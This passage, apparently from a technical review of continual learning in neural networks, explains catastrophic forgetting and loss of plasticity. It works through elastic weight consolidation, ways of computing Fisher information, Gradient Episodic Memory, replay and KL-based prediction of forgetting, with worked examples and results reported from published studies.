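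### Keeping facts that have changed

A system can also be too stable and keep giving outdated answers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls the failure to replace outdated beliefs without changing the rest "catastrophic memorizing". To test for it, the researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from between November 2025 and February 2026. They updated Qwen3-8B in three stages, each with 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy. After each stage, they tested the model on 50 changed facts and 50 stable ones, which were never among the changed facts used for training.

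SDFT, which trains the model on new facts while pulling its outputs toward those of its previous version, learned the changes poorly. Its score on stable facts also fell, from about 0.30 after the first stage to 0.15 after the third, although the method might be expected to protect those facts even if it learned fewer new ones. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, while its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, scored on average 1.6 points above the original model and did not show the same trade-off between changed and stable facts.

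Much of this pattern may come from the test itself. One of the supposedly changed facts was a twin city of São Paulo, with Buenos Aires as the correct answer, although a city can have several twins. Wikipedia editors also reorder lists and reformat names when the facts haven't changed. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment using only clear factual changes and giving partial credit for partly correct answers. This time SDFT no longer harmed the stable facts. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't harm them either, but neither method learned the changed facts. GRPO reached about 0.22 on the changed facts in the last stage without losing stable ones, and another method, SDPO, reached the same score from a baseline of 0.17.

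The cleaned version still supports the claim that some methods fail to update facts, but no longer supports the claim that they damage stable facts in the process. The methods may have failed simply because of too little training, since each stage trained on its 500 facts only once, in about 16 steps, and ordinary fine-tuning used a very low learning rate. Longer training might have taught the model more, but its effect on the stable facts is unknown.

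### Losing the ability to learn

SDFT restricts change deliberately, but ordinary training can also make a network less able to learn, an effect called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) traces the evidence in deep learning to 2017 work by Achille and colleagues, in which a network trained on blurred photographs then learned the sharp originals much less well. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found severe loss of plasticity in networks that learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence.

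One cause of lost plasticity is easiest to see in older networks that use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns each unit's input into an output s between 0 and 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of this curve, s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only 0.0099 at 0.99. A unit that early training has pushed close to 1 therefore barely changes, even when the correct output is now 0.

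In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe the effect of adding a small constant to that slope. With a constant of 0.1, a unit with an output of 0.99 learns about 11 times as fast. Their network then no longer favoured the items it had learned first. With a constant of zero, it favoured those items but forgot much less of them during later training. Raising the constant from zero to 0.1 thus moved the network from too little plasticity to too little stability. Another group had still found an advantage for early items after making its network more plastic, and Mermillod and colleagues suggest that differences in the training sets may explain the different result.

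Liu and colleagues attribute most of the lost plasticity in their language model to a similar effect. They keep each weight inside its cell with another S-shaped function, which also flattens toward its ends. Over six updates, the share of weights in the extreme 1% of that function's range rose from 0.28% to 2.38%. With a gentler setting that kept most weights away from the ends, the model retained more of its ability to learn but learned about half as much in total.

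Tests of old abilities can miss a decline in a model's ability to learn new material. In one run, Liu and colleagues added six sets of facts to an eight-billion-parameter model. They used replay and rounded the weights again after every second set to restore room for learning. At the end, the model still had at least 94% of its original recall of every earlier set. But its recall of a newly learned set had fallen from 76.1% for the first set to 37.6% for the sixth.

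*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes a remedy, continual backpropagation, which repeatedly finds the units that contribute least and resets them to fresh starting values. As Meinert and colleagues note, the rule for choosing these units is not designed to preserve abilities that the current data do not exercise. A unit that contributes little on the current data may still be needed for an earlier task, so a method that restores plasticity can cause forgetting.

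How much plasticity a network loses also depends on how suddenly its tasks change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that networks lost much less plasticity on four benchmarks when the change was gradual. Experiments that switch abruptly between tasks may therefore overstate the problem for a product whose users' requests change slowly.

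Developers can measure plasticity directly by giving a system the same kind of new task at different points in its training. Rolnick and colleagues did this with CLEAR, a reinforcement-learning method that uses replay. According to Meinert and colleagues, CLEAR learned a new task at a similar rate whether it came early or late, while keeping its performance on earlier tasks. The experiment covered only a small family of tasks. For a language model, a developer could set aside a small training set, train a temporary copy of each release on it, and compare how quickly the copies learn.

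## Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) steers training toward changes that barely affect the old task. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with a stronger pull on weights to which the old task is more sensitive. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared the penalty to a spring whose stiffness differs from weight to weight. They expected a good solution for the new task to lie near the old one, because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well.

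### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats the weights as unknown quantities and the training data as evidence about them. If the old and new data are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

ln p(θ | D_old, D_new) = ln p(D_new | θ) + ln p(θ | D_old) + constant

The left side measures how plausible a setting of the weights is given all the data. The first term on the right is the negative of the new loss, summed over the new examples. The second term contains everything the old data contribute. A developer who knew the distribution p(θ | D_old) could delete the old data and still find the weights that best suit both tasks.

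Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a neural network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the weights θ* at the end of the old training. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so

−ln p(θ | D_old) ≈ ½(θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*) + constant

F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities change when each weight changes. Near a minimum, it approximates the Hessian H of the old loss. It is easier to compute than H because it needs only first derivatives.

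The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to four quintillion entries for a model with two billion weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one value Fᵢ for each weight, and minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. The Bayesian argument implies that λ should equal the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones, if L_new and F are averages per example. Researchers tune it instead, because the approximations are too rough for the theoretical value to be reliable.

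Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition of the diagonal values:

Fᵢ = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y | x)·(∂ ln p(y | x)/∂θᵢ)²

For each old input and each possible output y, the calculation squares the derivative of y's log-probability with respect to weight i. It then averages these squares over the outputs, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to that output. All probabilities and derivatives are evaluated at θ*.

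A classifier with one weight w shows how this works. It answers "yes" with probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and "no" otherwise. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − s for "yes" and −s for "no", so

F = s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s)

A classifier that gives both classes equal probability (s = 0.5) has a Fisher information of 0.25. At s = 0.99 the Fisher information is 0.0099, because a small change in w barely changes the probability.

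### The penalty in the two-weight example

In the two-weight example, F = (10, 0.1) and λ = 1 give the penalty ½(10a² + 0.1b²), which equals the old loss. EWC therefore reaches the frontier point for c = 1, where a is about 0.091 and b is about 0.909. At that point the old loss is 0.083 and the new loss is 0.417.

A uniform penalty, with the same stiffness for both weights, does much worse. To reach the same new loss of 0.417, it needs a stiffness of about 1.83, which puts both weights at 0.354. The old loss is then 0.633, more than seven times as high. The uniform penalty restricts weight b even though moving it would raise the old loss only slightly, and it allows weight a to move too far.

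EWC's penalty matches the old loss here because that loss is quadratic, its minimum is at the anchor (the point from which the penalty measures changes), a and b do not interact, and the Fisher values equal the true curvatures. None of these conditions holds exactly for a real network.

### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, first tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They shuffled the pixels of every image in a fixed random order that differed between tasks, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in sequence, making 20 passes through each task's data and never returning to earlier tasks.

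With plain gradient descent, the network forgot more of the first task as training continued. A uniform penalty preserved more of it but prevented the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept its high accuracy on the old ones. Earlier attempts using settings such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, had achieved reasonable results on at most two shuffles. EWC handled longer sequences with only a modest rise in errors.

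The Fisher values also indicated which weights two tasks had in common. When the shuffling affected only 8 by 8 pixels, both tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. When it affected 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, they depended on different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit tests in a paper also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They too found much less forgetting than with plain training, and slightly slower learning of new tasks.

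In the second experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on ten Atari games drawn at random from 19 that a separate network could learn to play at human level. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. With plain training, the agent never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC it learned several, though its total remained below that of ten separate networks. These results are averages over ten sets of games with four runs each. λ was 400, and the penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of play.

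Besides EWC, the agent had a component that recognised which game it was playing, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a small number of weights specific to each game. Training also returned to the same games several times, which gave the agent a chance to relearn them. The experiment therefore supports EWC as part of a larger system but does not show how much the penalty would achieve alone.

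### Weights that act together

By keeping only the diagonal, EWC assumes that the effect of changing one weight does not depend on changes in the others. Two alternative old losses for the two-weight example show what can go wrong:

L_old = 2.5(a + b)² or L_old = 2.5(a − b)²

Both have a curvature of 5 along each weight, so EWC treats them identically. With λ = 1, it sets both weights to 0.167, and the penalty is 0.139. In the first case, the true old loss is 0.278, twice the penalty, because the two changes reinforce each other. In the second case, the changes cancel out and the old loss is zero, so training could have moved the weights to (1, 1) and solved both tasks perfectly, but the penalty left the new loss at 0.694. The underestimate in the first case grows with the number of weights, and with a thousand weights that act together in the same way, the true loss could be a thousand times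 the penalty.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured the problem in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The model was small enough that they could compute the full matrix. At each of nine noise levels, the diagonal approximation had a relative error of nearly 1.0, about the same as a matrix of zeros. Diffusion models may be an extreme case, because gradients from different examples in this one mostly pointed along the same line, which concentrates the curvature in one combination of weights. A penalty based on that direction reduced forgetting more than the diagonal penalty did.

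The Fisher diagonal can still identify sensitive weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of agents trained on a single game. The agents tolerated the noise better when it was scaled by the inverse of each weight's Fisher value, so that the weights rated most important changed least. The diagonal can therefore be useful for ranking weights even if the penalty poorly estimates the total damage.

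### Large moves

The same noise experiment revealed a second weakness. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also added noise only in directions where, according to the Fisher information, the weights had no effect. The agents' scores should not have changed, but they fell by as much as with noise that followed the inverse Fisher values. The researchers concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant, and that this was probably its main limitation.

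One reason is that the Fisher information describes the model only near θ*. Suppose the one-weight classifier has learned to answer "yes" with probability 0.99, which corresponds to w = 4.6. Later training pushes w to zero, so the probability falls to 0.5 and the loss on this question rises by 0.68. With λ = 1, the penalty for this move is

½ × 0.0099 × 4.6² ≈ 0.10

The loss is almost flat at the starting point, so the Fisher value is correct there, but the slope grows steeper as w falls. Raising λ would make up for the underestimate in this case, but in a larger model it would also strengthen the penalty on every other weight, including those whose estimates were already accurate.

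### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe in detail how they computed the Fisher values, and later researchers have used several methods. Van de Ven compared five of these methods on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten categories of photographs into five tasks of two categories each. He tuned λ separately for each and ran each 30 times.

| Method for the Fisher values | Final accuracy | Training time |
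|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One output per example, drawn from the model's probabilities | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Correct answer only ("empirical Fisher") | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Correct answer only, squared after adding up each batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

Every version improved on plain training by at least 13 points, but the differences among them are less certain. The exact method beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference if the runs are independent. On an easier set of digit tasks, all five methods reached about 99%. When time is short, Van de Ven recommends computing the values exactly on fewer examples, which lowered accuracy only slightly in the table.

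The exact method takes much more computation for a language model because it needs a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position in the text. Drawing one token from the model's own probabilities at each position requires only one gradient there and still gives the right answer on average.

Van de Ven suggests that the batch method is probably the most widely used, because popular software libraries include it. It can lose information that the other methods keep, because it sums the gradients of different examples before squaring them. If one example has a gradient of +1 for some weight and another has −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the sum is zero. Gradients cancel in this way at a minimum of the loss. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports this effect in a model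 that predicts battery wear. When the researchers computed the Fisher values from batches after training had converged, the penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss and had no effect, so they computed the values earlier in training instead.

The empirical Fisher has a related problem even without batches. It protects the old task less as the model learns that task better. For the classifier that answers "yes" with probability 0.99, the exact value is 0.0099, but using only the correct answer gives (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001. The penalty for moving w to zero falls from 0.10 to 0.001, while the actual rise in loss is still 0.68.

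*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) proposes reversing the signs of the model's output scores when computing the importance of each weight, so that a confident correct answer produces a large gradient instead of a tiny one. Liu and Chang tested this on a model that answers questions about images, training it on four tasks in sequence. On the second task, which asks whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC, which is close to guessing, and from 72.8% to 66.5% with the reversal. Both versions learned the last task equally well, at about 59%.

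The reversal also makes the penalty larger overall, and Liu and Chang kept the training settings of an earlier benchmark, so ordinary EWC with a higher λ might give some of the same improvement. Van de Ven found that the best λ for the batch method was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact method, so a value from one paper can be useless in another. Published values include 0.5 in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), which uses EWC as a baseline, and 400 in the original Atari experiment.

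Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, replace the separate Fisher calculation with the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps for each weight. In their EWC experiments, this took less than a second, compared with about 1,250 seconds for the Fisher values. On ten image tasks, the shortcut reached 75.3% accuracy and the usual method 76.0%, but the shortcut's accuracy dropped to 61.5% without rescaling to match the size of the Fisher values.

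### Task boundaries and old data

EWC requires a known end to each task, because that is when it records θ* and computes the Fisher values. A product that learns from its users may have no clear boundaries between tasks, since requests change gradually and several kinds of work arrive together. The Atari agent detected changes of game automatically, and giving it the correct game label improved its results only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, which makes the changes easy to detect.

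Another solution is to update the Fisher values on a fixed schedule. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) does this every 10,000 steps for agents in simulated environments. A schedule removes the need for task boundaries, but an update may come after the model has started to forget an old task. If the anchor also moves at that update, the penalty will then hold the weights at their damaged values.

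Computing the Fisher values also requires examples of the old task. The developer can delete these examples afterwards, which is an advantage over replay when they are private. But the developer has to store the old weights and a Fisher value for each, which adds eight gigabytes for a model with two billion weights at two bytes per number. Missing training data is a larger difficulty, because companies often release models without it, as Li and colleagues point out. Anyone outside the company who wants to protect such a model has to choose substitute data, and the penalty may not protect abilities that the substitute data does not exercise.

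### Penalties that accumulate

After several tasks, EWC needs either one penalty per old task or a single combined penalty. Ferenc Huszár argued in a 2018 note for a single penalty centred on the latest weights, and van de Ven uses this version. Either way, the Fisher values add up. In the two-weight example, b is almost free to move after one old task because its Fisher value is 0.1. After 100 old tasks with the same value, the total would be 10, and b would be as hard to move as a was after the first.

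Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, analyse this effect in a simple network, extending a calculation by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. Each task is to associate one random pattern with an answer. The network has M hidden units, and only its output weights W learn. Each task adds 1/M to the Fisher value of every output weight, so the stiffness at task t is t/M, and the network minimises

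½(W·x − y)² + (t/2M)‖W − W_previous‖²

where x is the pattern of activity in the hidden units and y the correct answer. If x has length 1, the solution is

W = W_previous + [M/(M + t)]·(y − W_previous·x)·x

The term in round brackets is the network's error on the new pattern before it learns. The factor M/(M + t) is therefore the share of that error that learning removes. For a network with 100 hidden units, this share is 91% at the tenth task, 50% at the hundredth and 9% at the thousandth. Once t is much larger than M, the share falls in proportion to 1/t, but it never reaches zero.

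A common response is to replace the sum with a moving average. In their experiments, Raghunathan and colleagues set the stored values after each task to 90% of the previous values plus 10% of the new task's. The total no longer grows without limit, so the model loses less plasticity. However, the protection for each old task shrinks by a tenth with every later task, and only 12% remains after 20 of them, which makes the model less stable.

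The experiments also show that EWC depends on spare capacity, at least when tasks have little in common. After ten shuffled-digit tasks, networks with two hidden layers averaged 41.9% accuracy with about 13,000 weights, 56.5% with about 26,000 and 73.3% with about 55,000. Raghunathan and colleagues propose adding new units, which carry no penalty, when the existing ones are too constrained. Their growing network reached 79.4% with about 49,000 weights. Its accuracy also declined over 50 tasks, to about 48%, but it finished ahead of two fixed-size networks.

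Extra capacity did not help when the network started from features another network had learned from photographs. On a set of five tasks, accuracy was 85.0% with 82,000 trainable weights and 84.7% with 1.5 million. Large language models have learned features and a lot of capacity, so accumulating penalties may take much longer to affect them. Raghunathan and colleagues expect the penalties to affect them eventually, but their experiments used only small networks.

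### When the system has to infer the task

Most of the good results for EWC come from tests that identify the current task for the network. In van de Ven's experiments, each task had its own output layer, and the test selected the right one. The network had to distinguish a 0 from a 1, for example, but never a 0 from a 7, which belonged to a different task.

EWC does much worse without this help. Liu and Chang trained networks on 100 kinds of photograph, one group at a time, then tested them on all 100 together. Ordinary EWC scored 20.8% when the kinds were split into five equal groups, 10.6% with ten groups and 5.3% with twenty. A network that got everything in the newest group right and everything else wrong would score 20%, 10% and 5%. Their corrected version reached 54.8%, 35.0% and 17.2%, so it still lost most of its accuracy in the longest sequence. They built on PyCIL, one of the libraries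 in which van de Ven found the batch approximation, and this may have lowered ordinary EWC's scores.

These tests are hard because the new data contain no examples of the old groups. The correct answer is always a new label, so training can reduce the loss by lowering the scores of all the old labels, whatever the image shows. A penalty limits how far the weights move but does not train the network to distinguish old labels from new ones.

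Accuracy can also be lower when tasks share two labels. Raghunathan and colleagues divided the ten digits into five pairs and trained a network to assign one digit in each pair to the first label and the other to the second, without indicating which pair it was seeing. Networks with EWC reached 70% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Van de Ven's networks reached 99% with a separate output layer for each pair of digits, although they were also much larger.

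A language model is usually in the harder position, because it has one set of outputs for everything and is not given a label for the stage of training a question belongs to. Unlike the digit images, however, its prompt often contains strong clues about the stage.

### EWC in language models

EWC applies only to weight updates, since a rewritten prompt has no trained weights to hold in place. Researchers have used it with LoRA adapters and on all of a language model's weights. *GAIN* (2026) tests it with LoRA on GPT-2 Large, an older model with fewer than a billion weights, and estimates the Fisher values from only 64 training sequences per subject area. Its forgetting measure is positive when earlier subjects got worse and negative when they improved. Forgetting was +3.3% with λ at 1,000, −5.3% at 10,000 and −11.7% at 100,000, but each increase in λ reduced how much the model learned about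 the new subject. *GAIN*'s own method did better than the strongest EWC setting on both forgetting and learning the new subject.

An adapter complicates the penalty because the model uses only the product BA. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but a penalty on the separate numbers counts this as a large change. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EWC and similar methods as still underexplored for such adapters.

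Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) report the most direct test on a full language model in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Full-Parameter Continual Pre-Training of Gemma2*. They wanted to improve the Lithuanian of Google's Gemma 2 without damaging its English. They trained all the weights of the two-billion-parameter version to predict the next token in a tenth of the Lithuanian text in CulturaX, a collection of web text.

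Gemma 2's original training data are not public, so the researchers computed the Fisher values from MMLU, a set of 15,908 exam questions in 57 subjects. They used the empirical Fisher, which is based on correct answers. They then trained the model with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², and tested each version in English and Lithuanian on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and school mathematics. The experiment took about 24 hours on eight H100 processors.

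| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| λ = 0 (no EWC) | Accuracy fell sharply, in most cases below that of the original model |
| λ from 10² to 10⁹ | Less forgetting on all 7 English benchmarks, and better results than the original model on 5 of 7 Lithuanian ones |
| λ = 10¹² | Accuracy close to the original model, which had barely changed |

The five Lithuanian benchmarks that improved were ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. The penalty also preserved Gemma 2's ability to solve school mathematics problems, which declined after training on the Lithuanian text without the penalty. This is encouraging because the Fisher values were computed on a different benchmark, so the protection extended beyond the questions in that benchmark.

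The model did better on Lithuanian benchmarks when trained with a penalty on change than when trained without restriction. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that knowledge from the original training was useful for the new task. The benchmarks also test skills other than Lithuanian, such as mathematics, which the web text contained little of. To measure fluency more directly, the researchers had a Lithuanian language model judge how natural Gemma 2's answers were. Stronger penalties tended to make the answers less natural, as expected from the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

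The study leaves open how much the Fisher values contributed. It did not test a uniform penalty, replay or a lower learning rate, any of which might also have kept the model close to its original weights. The running time suggests a single run for each λ, so there is no estimate of the variation between runs. The study also covered only one update, and it used MMLU both to compute the Fisher values and as one of the tests.

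### Why a penalty is not a limit

A penalty makes old-task loss expensive, but a large enough gain on the new task can still pay for it. In the two-weight example, EWC with λ = 1 left an old loss of 0.083. Now suppose the new loss is ten times as steep:

L_new = 5((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²)

With the same λ and Fisher values, a moves to 0.5 and b to 0.99, and the old loss rises to 1.30. If the new loss is 100 times as steep as it was originally, the old loss rises to 4.18, not far below the 5.05 reached by training with no penalty. The approximation is exact in all three cases. The old loss differs because λ sets the rate at which training trades one loss for the other but does not limit the total increase in the old loss.

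EWC does limit its own estimate of the damage. Training starts at θ*, where the penalty is zero. If it ends with a lower value of the whole objective, the penalty cannot be larger than the fall in the new loss, and so

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² ≤ [L_new(θ*) − L_new(θ)]/λ

In the original example, this limits the estimated old loss to at most 0.583, and its actual value is 0.083. The limit rises with the possible gain on the new task, so a developer who keeps λ fixed allows more damage when an update is more valuable. The limit also applies only to the estimate. For the confident classifier, the empirical Fisher gave an estimate of 0.001 when the real loss rose by 0.68.

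In the example with a new loss ten times as steep, raising λ to 10 would bring the old loss back to 0.083. For a real model, a developer has to measure performance on the old task and either adjust λ until the loss is acceptable or reject the update.

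## Limiting old-task loss during weight training

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates the damage to old abilities from how far each weight moves. Developers can also measure these abilities directly during training by checking the loss on stored old examples or comparing the model's answers with those of an earlier version. They can train on the old examples again.

### Gradient Episodic Memory

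Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced backward transfer together with a training method, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM). It stores some examples from each task and forbids any rise in the loss on them. While the model learns a new task, the problem is to

minimise L_new(θ), subject to Lₖ(θ) ≤ Lₖ(θ_before) for every earlier task k

Here Lₖ is the average loss on the stored examples from task k, and θ_before is the weights at the end of the previous task. The losses on old tasks can still fall.

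GEM applies this rule one step at a time by comparing gradients. If g is the gradient of the new loss and gₖ the gradient of an old one, a small step −ηg changes the old loss by about −η(g·gₖ). When the inner product g·gₖ is negative, GEM replaces g with the closest vector that has no negative inner product with any old gradient. With a single old task, the corrected gradient is

g̃ = g − [(g·g_old)/(g_old·g_old)]·g_old

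Suppose the new gradient is (2, 1) and the old one is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so the step would raise the old loss. The old gradient's squared length is 2, which gives

g̃ = (2, 1) + ½(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

This vector is perpendicular to the old gradient. With η = 0.1, the original step would lower the new loss by about 0.5 and raise the old loss by about 0.1. The corrected step lowers the new loss by about 0.45 and, to a first approximation, leaves the old loss unchanged.

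With 20 old tasks, GEM needs 20 extra gradients at every step. A variant called A-GEM needs only one, because it constrains the average loss over all the old tasks. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that one old task can then get worse as long as the old tasks improve on average. For example, an update that lowers one old loss by 0.3 and raises another by 0.1 satisfies A-GEM's constraint but violates GEM's. However, GEM's separate constraints can block useful updates, so *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) credits A-GEM with the better guarantee for average accuracy.

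Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on their 20 rotated-digit tasks, with five passes through each task's data:

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| EWC | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| GEM | 0.89 | −0.02 |

A network trained on all the tasks mixed together also reached 0.89. GEM stored 256 examples per task, about a quarter of each training set. On a sequence of photograph tasks, its accuracy was 65.4% with 5,120 stored examples in total and 48.7% with 200.

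### What the gradient test misses

GEM's test uses only gradients, so it ignores curvature. In the two-weight example, the gradient of the old loss is zero at the start, so the first step passes the test whatever its direction. That step still raises the old loss, by 0.0505 with η = 0.1 and by 1.26 with η = 0.5.

From the second step onward, the correction limits the old loss to a small further rise, which comes from curvature. With η = 0.1, the old loss ends at about 0.053, compared with 5.05 for unrestricted training, and the new loss ends at about 0.455. Each test compares the old loss only with its current level, so GEM does not have to undo damage from earlier steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato partly compensate with a small constant that pushes corrected updates toward lower old losses.

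The other gap is between the stored examples and the task they represent. A network can fit 256 stored digits perfectly and still misclassify other digits of the same kind. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured backward transfer on separate test images and found that it fell from +0.05 with one pass through the data to −0.02 with five. A few hundred stored prompts would cover an even smaller part of what a language model's users ask.

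### Replay with old answers and with new ones

When replayed examples make up a share ρ of each batch, training minimises

(1 − ρ)L_new + ρL_old

This is the weighted sum used to trace the frontier in the two-weight example, with c = ρ/(1 − ρ), so a 10% share corresponds to c = 0.11. Replay recomputes the old loss at the current weights, so it doesn't rely, as EWC does, on an estimate made at the old weights. Neither replay nor EWC's penalty sets an upper limit on the old loss.

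*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple model that divides its probability between an old kind of output and a new kind. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the old share to zero, even though the model could represent both. If old examples are mixed into the training data, a method called replay, the old share settles at exactly their fraction of the data. But a language model can keep an old skill without old examples making up most of its training data, because its prompt often shows which kind of output is appropriate.

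Ordinary replay reuses the original reference answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, replaced them with on-policy data, which the model being trained generates itself. After each task, the current model answers prompts from earlier tasks. A scorer ranks the answers, and the best ones go into the training data for the next task. The model already assigns these answers high probability, so training on them mostly keeps its behaviour close to what it was.

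Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Each task had 5,000 training examples, so a 10% budget for On-Policy Replay meant 500 old ones. They averaged the results over three runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the final accuracy and backward transfer, both in percentage points, were:

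| Replay budget | Ordinary replay: accuracy | Ordinary replay: backward transfer | On-Policy Replay: accuracy | On-Policy Replay: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| 2% | 63.68 | −3.89 | 65.59 | −1.71 |
| 5% | 64.50 | −3.53 | 65.78 | −1.43 |
| 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 | 65.92 | −0.65 |

Without replay, accuracy was 55.02 and backward transfer was −13.93. On-Policy Replay with a 10% budget removed almost all of this forgetting, but ordinary replay achieved about 95% of the same improvement. Using the model's own answers made a larger difference at the 1% budget.

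At 10%, ordinary replay had slightly higher final accuracy because the model had learned the tasks better to begin with. The scores just after learning, calculated from the averages, were about 67.3 with ordinary replay and 66.5 with On-Policy Replay. On-Policy Replay reduced forgetting, but the model learned new tasks slightly less well.

The same trade-off was much larger for SDFT, which pulls a model's outputs toward those of its previous version. Its backward transfer was −1.00, better than that of On-Policy Replay with a 1% budget, but it scored 27.8 on meeting summaries, compared with 63.8 for On-Policy Replay.

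On-policy answers helped only when they scored well. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the lowest-scoring answers, backward transfer at the 10% budget was −3.47, worse than with ordinary replay. They had predicted this because the model assigns such answers low probability. But low-scoring answers are also more likely to be wrong, so the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

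A version that ranked answers by the model's confidence needed no reference answers and did nearly as well overall. On one arithmetic task it scored eight points lower, because the model assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a small training step can move the model's answers to old prompts. The bound covers the gradient from the replayed examples but not the new task's gradient, so although On-Policy Replay reduces forgetting, it does not guarantee a limit on it.

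### Predicting forgetting from the model's answers

GEM and replay both need old prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that a developer can predict forgetting from the new task alone. Their predictor is the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) ln[π₀(y | x)/π(y | x)]

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the starting model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "It's Canberra" with 0.2 and "Sydney" with 0.2. Training could make the model 99% correct while keeping the two right answers in their original proportion, at 0.7425 and 0.2475. Its divergence from the starting model would then be 0.43. Training on a teacher who always writes "It's Canberra" might instead give probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, in the same order. This model is equally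 accurate, but its divergence is 2.74.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. GRPO rewarded only correct answers and did not penalise moving away from the starting model. They tested the trained models on six benchmarks of other abilities, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. When accuracy on the new task was similar, GRPO preserved these other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. They also ran the same comparison on a robot-control model.

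They also built a task small enough that they could train many networks to completion. In it, any even digit counts as a correct label for an even number, and any odd digit for an odd one. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing that the network had learned earlier. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. A Fisher-weighted measure of weight change, close to what EWC penalises, explained only 58%. For the language models, the KL-based curve explained 71%.

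Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the explanation. For the digit task, they calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs and used them for supervised fine-tuning. That network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the advantage did not depend on using a reward. They also proved that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under certain mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the perfectly scoring model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The theorem measures the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π‖π₀).

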